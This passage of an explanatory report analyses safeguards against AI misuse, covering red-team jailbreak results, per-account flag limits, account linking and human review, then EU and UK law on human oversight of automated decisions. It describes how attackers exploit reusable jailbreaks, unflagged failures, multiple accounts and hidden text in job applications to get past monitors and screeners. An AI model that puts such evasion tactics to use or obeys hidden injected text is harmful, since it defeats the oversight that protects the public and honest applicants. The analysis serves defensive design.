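For the 2025 card, OpenAI recruited a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. It consisted of 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety, whom OpenAI asked to collect conversations that together gave dangerous help. They made 179 submissions, including some they considered safe, and 16 of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. Because the red team chose what to submit, 16 in 179 is not an attack success rate. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses behind those 16 or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had the advantage of seeing the monitor's reasoning, found seven attacks that worked across many requests, and OpenAI fixed those too.

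Cunningham and colleagues asked participants to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden requests, and counted their attempts. They tested each candidate method on eight questions, and a grader compared the answers with a list of points that a useful answer should contain. They called a method a high-risk vulnerability if, on at least six questions, its answers were at least half as complete as an unprotected model's.

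Participants found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. Testers of the older design had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The new system is probably harder to beat, but luck could explain the difference. It is also much cheaper to run and refuses fewer queries, so it would be worth adopting even if it were only as secure as the old one.

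Four private organisations testing Astra received more feedback about blocked requests than ordinary users get, but found no jailbreak that met the severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI then addressed them.

### How many flags to allow

Suppose that every failed attempt adds a flag and the company stops the account at flag number *t*. If attempts are independent, the earlier formula for repeated tries gives the attacker's chance of succeeding before then:

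$$1 - (1-a)^t.$$

The table uses an attack success rate of 2%, close to both the 2.4% estimate and Astra's 1.8% on biology. It compares the attacker with an honest user who makes 1,000 requests and faces a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Flags before the company stops the account | Attacker succeeds first | Honest user reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 63% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 26% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 8% |
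| 5 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 18% | 1 in 9 million |
| 30 | 45% | practically never |

Apple's limit of 30 would be a poor choice here. It would give an attacker an almost even chance of getting a dangerous answer and protect honest users hardly better than a limit of 10. With a million honest users, a limit of one flag would stop about 632,000 accounts, and a limit of five about 3,700. A limit of five looks like a reasonable compromise if a 9.6% chance of one dangerous answer is tolerable.

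The best limit on flags per user depends heavily on the false alarm rate. At Anthropic's original rate of 0.38%, about a third of honest users would reach five flags in 1,000 requests, compared with about 1 in 5,800 at a rate of 0.05%. A lower false alarm rate therefore lets the company set a lower limit, which leaves attackers fewer tries.

False alarms fall mostly on people whose work resembles an attack, not evenly on everyone as these figures assume. If all of Anthropic's refusals affected the same 1% of users, those users would face a false alarm rate of 5% and reach five flags after about 100 requests on average. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra, found a similar rate. The protected model allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused 82.9% of harmful requests, up from 66.2%. At 4.7% per request, about half of honest biologists would get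 at least five refusals in 100 requests. SecureBio also counted evasive answers by the model itself, which don't necessarily add a flag to the account.

Flags also have to expire, because an honest user who makes 1,000 requests a month would collect 12 flags a year on average and would almost certainly pass five. But if the count restarts every month, someone with four failures a month can continue indefinitely, with a 38% chance of at least one success within six months. A human reviewer can see whether the flags are scattered accidents or months of work towards the same dangerous goal, which a count can't show.

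The formula underestimates an attacker's chance of success if some failed attempts go unflagged, for example because the model gives a useless answer that no monitor flags. If the monitors flag only half of the failed attempts, an attacker with a limit of five flags has an 18% chance of success instead of 9.6%. Reviewers' mistakes have a similar effect. If a reviewer checks the account after every five flags, clears half of the attackers and resets their count, the chance is also about 18%.

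### What attackers learn from failure

Real attempts are not independent. If an attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance of success by two percentage points, starting from 2%, the attacker has a 27% chance of succeeding before the fifth flag.

At the other extreme, trying again may not help, for example if a few attackers have a method that always works and the rest never succeed. The limit then makes no difference, because those who succeed are never flagged. Lowering it would only affect honest users, so the company should fix the weakness instead.

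Anthropic's test shows why an average success rate can mislead. The test found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, a rate of 0.0005%, but most of those attempts were part of a search for a reusable method. The method that succeeded took about 30 hours to find and then worked on at least six of the eight questions. For the person who had it, the success rate rose from almost zero to at least 75%.

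This matters for OpenAI's argument that persistent probing is more worrying than one answer slipping through. OpenAI expects that someone planning a biological attack would need repeated help, tailored to their problems, over several steps. If an attacker needs three successes and each attempt has an independent 2% chance, the chance of getting all three before the fifth flag is about 0.03%. But if the attacker can reuse a method that worked once, the second and third successes are easy, so the chance of getting all three is much closer to the 9.6% chance of getting the first.

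Some attackers who get past the monitor will still get bad advice, because an attack can make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on the older system reduced the model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%, respectively. The gap between the two results suggests that companies shouldn't count on this effect for protection.

Measuring repeated attempts directly is better than assuming they are independent. In one of OpenAI's tests of Astra, attack software adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. The result for *n* = 5 is more informative about a five-flag limit than any calculation from the single-attempt rate. But this test covers the model alone, so a company would need to repeat it with the monitors switched on.

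### Linking accounts

A limit of five flags does little to stop a banned user who can open another account. Six accounts with five flags each allow 30 failures, which gives the same 45% chance as one account with a limit of 30. In 2025 OpenAI said that it had measures against banned users who return and people who use several accounts. The Astra card says that someone can do something harmful by combining steps across sessions, accounts and products, even if each step is permissible on its own.

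Linking one user's attempts is harder when people reach the model through another company's app, because all the traffic may arrive under one account. An app that sends a million harmless requests would collect about 1,000 flags at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Blocking the app would cut off all its users, but ignoring its flags would let an attacker among them go unnoticed. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each user, so that it can act against one person without closing the app's account. The identifier is optional, and if an app omits it or assigns it carelessly, OpenAI still can't reliably link each user's requests.

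Mistakenly linking users can also harm honest people. If a company treated 50 biologists on one university network as a single user, their combined flags would soon exceed any sensible limit. A shared network should therefore prompt a closer look, but it is not enough evidence to combine the users' flag counts. Better evidence of identity reduces these mistakes but requires the company to collect more information about everyone.

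### When closing the account is too late

A human reviewer who closes an account can't take back an answer the user has already read. Review after the model has answered helps only if the attacker still needs something else from the model, or if the company can alert the authorities in time.

For biological weapons, OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months of probing, so a review within a day or two could still interrupt the work. To test this, it sent two days of red-team traffic through its normal enforcement process. The process queued every active red teamer for human review, and staff banned them all. This is encouraging, but the group was probably small. If it consisted of the 16 experts, the process could still miss up to 17% of such users. The red teamers were also unusually determined, and OpenAI doesn't say how many honest users were in the same queue.

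Cyberattacks can leave less time. In a supervised test, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and wrote a working attack within 12 hours. Someone who bypassed the safeguards and got similar help could have a finished tool before the next working day. A review queue fast enough for biology requests could be too slow to help here, and the most serious cyber requests have to be approved or refused before the model answers.

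An attacker can also keep trying while the case waits for review. If the account stays open after the fifth flag and the user makes 20 more attempts before anyone looks, the chance of success rises from 9.6% to 40%. The company should restrict the account as soon as it reaches the limit, even if a person decides later whether to close it. The restriction can be partial. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts assessed as higher risk get a version of the model that refuses a wider range of cyber requests, and the monitors look at more of their activity. An honest user could continue with most other work.

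### Blocking the answer or holding it for review

Blocking first and reviewing later stops the answer at once, but it also denies honest users an answer they may need. The alternative is to hold the answer until a person has checked it. If a service receives 100 million requests a day and refuses 0.05% of them, checking those 50,000 requests at three minutes each would take more than 300 full-time reviewers. Checking the 5.5% that Anthropic's first stage escalates would take more than 34,000. Only software can check that many answers before they are sent, and it can do so quickly enough that most users would hardly notice the delay.

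A person who reviews a blocked answer may mistakenly release something dangerous. Suppose that 1 blocked request in 1,000 belongs to a serious attack that would cause $1 million in harm, that a check costs $5, and that reviewers wrongly release 5% of the dangerous answers. Each review then costs about $55 on average, including $50 in expected harm from wrongly released answers. A review is worth that much when a researcher's experiment depends on the answer, but not when a student can look it up elsewhere. Companies should therefore block by default and let users request a review when the answer matters enough to them.

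Privacy is another reason not to send every flag to a person, since conversations can contain medical details or unpublished research. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says that trained staff assess flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and behaviour over time, and that their access to user data is limited and confidential. Reading more of a conversation makes a correct decision more likely but exposes more private information. With a limit of one flag, a reviewer would read some of the conversations of 63% of the honest users in the table, compared with 0.4% with a limit of five.

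Some business customers pay for services that don't store their conversations. This protects their data but may leave little for a person to review afterward, so the provider has to rely more on blocking answers as they are written.

Blocking disrupts legitimate specialists most. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including some that doesn't appear to involve cybersecurity. Better classifiers help. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that flags on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5% with Anthropic's newer classifiers, with little change in resistance to attacks. Even 5% is 100 times the average refusal rate in Anthropic's trial, so someone who does this kind of work every day would still reach an account limit quickly.

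For these users, checking the person once makes more sense than checking every answer. OpenAI's trusted access programme for security work does this. Defenders show that software flaws are exploitable to decide what to fix first. On test tasks that required this, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with trusted access. The programme still runs the monitors and blocks the most dangerous help, because an approved user may misuse the access or lose control of the account. OpenAI also requires individual members to turn on stronger account security, since a stolen trusted account would be far more useful to an attacker than a new account.

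## Human review required by law in the EU and the UK

AI companies can largely decide which flagged accounts a person should review. An employer in the EU or the UK that uses software to reject job applicants has less freedom, because the law may require a person to take part in the decision or reconsider it afterwards. This duty depends mainly on the type of decision and how it affects the person. None of the rules below sets an attack success rate above which human review becomes compulsory.

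The rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the EU's main privacy law), the EU AI Act, and UK data protection law as Parliament amended it in 2025.

| Rule | What triggers human involvement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A decision with such effects and no meaningful human involvement | 5 February 2026 |
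| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | A match from a remote biometric identification system | 2 December 2027 |

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's introductory text gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person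 obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having the software produce only a score, which someone else uses to make the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

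The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the German court's description, in which an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". It also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, could not explain it.

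Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* also notes that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects, and that Article 22 can bind the supplier of a score as well as the organisation that uses it. Having a person at the end of the process therefore does not guarantee compliance if that person nearly always follows the score.

### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

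The AI Act regulates the system itself. It divides duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products and AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as education and asylum.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that they know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias.

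The strictest requirement concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person's face in a crowd. However accurate the system is, the deployer may not act on any match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most important uses.

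The word "separately" matters. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the second person copies the first, the figure stays at 20%. According to the EDPS, a second reviewer can check the first reviewer's decision or judge the case without knowing it, and not knowing it reduces the influence of the first judgment.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their output, and where appropriate their providers must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err (European Commission, *Article 15*). Hidden text in a job application fits that description. But Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate. It requires protection "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and leaves the measurement of robustness to benchmarks that the Commission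 is supposed to encourage. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) find legal shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. They must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

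The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

A provider that lawfully put a type and model of AI system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it without additional obligations as long as the design stays the same, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The full requirements apply if the design changes significantly. This could discourage a provider from redesigning a system that testers have found easy to manipulate, although a small security fix may not count as a significant change.

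### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the EU's version of Article 22 after Brexit but has now replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how much the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically.

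Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A UK organisation can now automate most significant decisions if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive data.

The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets the government specify by regulation which cases count. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review should be timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

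Under the Act, a decision by the intelligence services is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Such a decision is therefore not entirely automated if an official could have stepped in but never did. Under the ordinary test, which depends on actual involvement, that official's presence would probably not be enough.

A recruiter who approves every rejection unread would fail both the EU and the UK tests. A recruiter who reads each application carefully but almost always agrees with the software is probably meaningfully involved under the UK test, but might still fail the EU one. Laux and Ruschemeier interpret SCHUFA to mean that a decision is automated if it rested decisively on the software's decision, even if the person had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation can meet the AI Act's oversight requirements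 and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### A hiring screener that applicants can manipulate

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 job applications, and software shortlists the 100 with the highest scores. Forty applicants who would not otherwise have made the shortlist add hidden text that the software reads but a person does not see. The attack works for half of them, so 20 honest applicants lose their places on the shortlist.

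To catch the manipulation, the employer needs to check the shortlist. Recruiters who read the 100 applications without seeing the scores can judge the visible qualifications, which hidden text doesn't change. At five minutes each, this takes a little over eight hours. If they remove 16 of the 20 manipulated applications, the employer should offer the free places to the next applicants in the ranking, so that the check also helps the people whom the manipulation displaced.

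The other 900 applicants have a different interest, because they want someone to consider their applications properly. Checking the shortlist and interviewing the people on it don't achieve that. The ruling in SCHUFA depended on the fact that a low score nearly always led to refusal, and here a low score always does.

In the EU, the employer would therefore need one of the exceptions or a person who is genuinely involved in the rejections. The exception for automation that is necessary for entering into a contract is doubtful here, because recruiters could read all 900 applications in 75 hours. Consent is also a weak basis if applicants fear being rejected for refusing it. In the UK, the employer could usually let the software reject people and offer human intervention afterwards. If 90 applicants asked for it and each case took 15 minutes, the work would take about 22 hours instead of 75,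 but an applicant whom the software wrongly rejected would get no help unless they asked. If the screener also used information about disability or ethnic origin, the UK's stricter rules could apply.

The employer might instead install software that detects hidden text and automatically rejects anyone it flags. Suppose it flags 36 of the 40 manipulated applications and 1% of the 960 honest ones, perhaps because of text left over from a template. About 10 of the 46 rejected applicants would be innocent. Each rejection is also a significant decision about a person, so applicants keep the right to contest it even if the employer calls the software a security measure. The GDPR's introductory text mentions automated decisions for monitoring fraud, but only where the law expressly authorises them.

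The AI Act will add duties from December 2027. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations*, a guide from a compliance company, lists CV screening tools among the high-risk uses in Annex III. However, providers can decide for themselves that an Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A screener that scores applications before anyone has read them doesn't fit that example. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the exception because automation bias may cause people to defer to a system that its provider describes as only support.

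### What an attack test adds to the risk file

Many deployers wrongly assume that compliance is the vendor's job, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals. They need their own evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system, and of how they escalate problems. An attack test can provide some of this evidence. For the hiring screener, the file should record:

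- who tested it, what they tried and how many attempts they made
- the share of manipulated applications that reached the shortlist, and how many honest applicants they displaced
- how many of those manipulated applications recruiters then caught
- the success rate at which the employer will stop using the screener until someone has fixed it

The last item makes it easier to comply with Article 26, because the employer has already decided which result would be serious enough to suspend use. The employer can also use the attack success rate in the earlier comparison of expected costs to choose how many shortlisted applications to check.

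A low attack success rate doesn't justify automatically rejecting applicants without a hearing. Suppose the screener also rejects 40 suitable applicants because their careers are unusual. Reducing the attack success rate from 50% to zero would return 20 displaced applicants to the shortlist but wouldn't help those 40. The employer would need to estimate separately how often the screener rejects suitable people and whether it does so more often for some groups. A high attack success rate doesn't justify treating every unusual application as fraud, either.

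Random audits have the same limitation. The EDPS warns that people whose cases are not selected may suffer unnoticed errors and have no immediate way to correct them. An audit of 5% of the rejections might reveal that the screener is unfair, but it would leave 855 of the 900 rejected applicants without human review.

### Reasons to require a person

One argument for mandatory review is that people deserve to have someone consider them as individuals. According to the CJEU's judgment, SCHUFA bases its scores on the assumption that a person will behave like others with comparable characteristics. That assumption may be accurate on average and still be wrong about the woman who wanted the loan. On this view, rejecting someone purely because they resemble a group offends their dignity, even if a human decision-maker would make more mistakes overall.

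People also need a way to contest a decision. A rejected applicant can't challenge a score if the supplier keeps secret how it was calculated. They need a person who can explain the result, consider new facts and change the decision. That person or their organisation can also be held accountable, and a court can examine what they did.

A hearing with a human reviewer can also uncover errors that don't show up in the score. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that encounters undocumented hardship, or income records that conflict with what the claimant declared. In hiring, an applicant could explain that a two-year gap was due to an illness. The software might reject the applicant with high confidence because it has no data about the illness.

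The arguments from dignity and contestability hold even when review corrects few decisions, so the earlier break-even formula cannot be used to judge them. The argument that review corrects errors holds only if the reviewer has the time and information to find them. A reviewer without these may also be the wrong person to hold accountable.

### Objections from Green and Elish

Ben Green makes this objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which the EDPS cites. He argues that people often can't perform the oversight that policies demand, and that requiring it can then make things worse by legitimising flawed systems that an institution might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. He proposes that institutions first prove, with evidence, that oversight works.

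The EDPS similarly recommends institutional review before deployment, such as public evaluation and approval, and says systems that violate fundamental rights should be banned. A private employer has no obvious public body to approve its hiring software, but it could test its reviewers before relying on them.

Green's objection is strongest against routine checking, where a recruiter sees the same application as the software and has half a minute to approve the result. It is weaker against appeals, because the applicant can supply facts that the software didn't have. Passport investigators also get new information when they take a new photograph. If recruiters fail at routine checking, their employer has good reason to change or stop the automated screening, but no reason to abolish appeals.

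Human oversight can also harm the overseer. Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system's failure a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the harm and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. The EDPS describes a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been distracted and that Uber's design had not done enough to prevent this.

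A recruiter who must approve 900 rejections in an eight-hour day has 32 seconds for each. If some of those rejections turn out to be discriminatory, the recruiter will be on record as having approved them, although the employer chose the software and the workload. The EDPS recommends investigating why the process allowed such a failure before blaming the person who missed it.

### Whether overseers correct bad recommendations

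Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, whose study the EDPS summarises, ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on decisions in human resources and lending. Some participants received AI recommendations, from either a system designed to reduce bias or one that was not, and others received none. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

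This is a serious problem for laws that rely on overseers to correct discrimination. If people follow fair and unfair advice equally often, the quality of the outcome depends mainly on the software. The experiment didn't involve applicants who manipulated the system, so an employer can't use it to estimate how many applications with hidden text recruiters would catch. Recruiters may find these easier to spot than unfair advice, since an applicant with obviously poor qualifications can look out of place on a shortlist.

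Explanations don't always help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, also described by the EDPS, participants chose antidepressants less accurately when they saw wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations. Radiologists in the earlier mammogram study also did much worse when the software's suggestion was wrong.

Evidence from routine use is harder to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This could reflect either automation bias or excellent oversight. If a system is right 95% of the time, reviewers who correct every mistake and change nothing else will agree with it in 95% of cases. Reviewers who override 5% of its decisions at random will also agree with it in 95% of cases, but they will correct only 5% of the mistakes. Telling the two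 apart requires independent evidence of which decisions were wrong.

### Enforcing awareness of automation bias

This makes the AI Act's wording on automation bias difficult to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers must do more than put a warning in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But Article 14 places the explicit duty on the provider, while the deployer controls many causes of automation bias, including workload and training. They think Article 26 plausibly requires deployers to address the causes they control, though that article doesn't mention automation bias.

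Proving a breach is even harder, because one bad decision rarely shows that automation bias influenced the reviewer, and recreating the process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could check what information the reviewers were given and whether timestamps suggest that the reviewers paid too little attention. The recruiter's 32 seconds per application would be useful evidence if the employer still had the logs.

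People often disagree about what the correct decision would have been. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a provider considers its hiring software fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. But one more invitation to a woman would make the rates equal, and the employer may reasonably think the process was fair. EU discrimination law also doesn't bind the employer to the provider's 80% rule. Attacks are easier to test than fairness because there is usually a clear answer to whether an application contains hidden text.

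If providers encourage reviewers to doubt every output, reviewers may also overrule correct decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now being written for the AI Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, covering other biases as well as automation bias.

The EDPS's recommendations are practical advice, not a legal interpretation, and focus on reviewers' working conditions. Reviewers need enough time, relevant expertise, training that includes examples of system failures, and the freedom to override the software without fear of punishment. That freedom is hard to provide in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to decide how much support unemployed people should get. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

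The EDPS also suggests that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's answer. This is particularly useful for the hiring screener because it keeps the hidden text and the score it produces from influencing the first reading. The EDPS's advice to sample more low-confidence cases is less useful here because manipulated applications may not be among them.

An employer could follow Green's proposal by testing its reviewers before launch. It could take 40 applications that experienced recruiters independently consider suitable, label them as software rejections, and mix them with genuine rejections at the reviewers' normal workload. If reviewers overturned 30 of the 40, their success rate would be 75%, with a 95% interval of about 59% to 87%. If they overturned only 5, the employer would have strong evidence that its review was a formality, and it should fix the review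 before using the software on real applicants.
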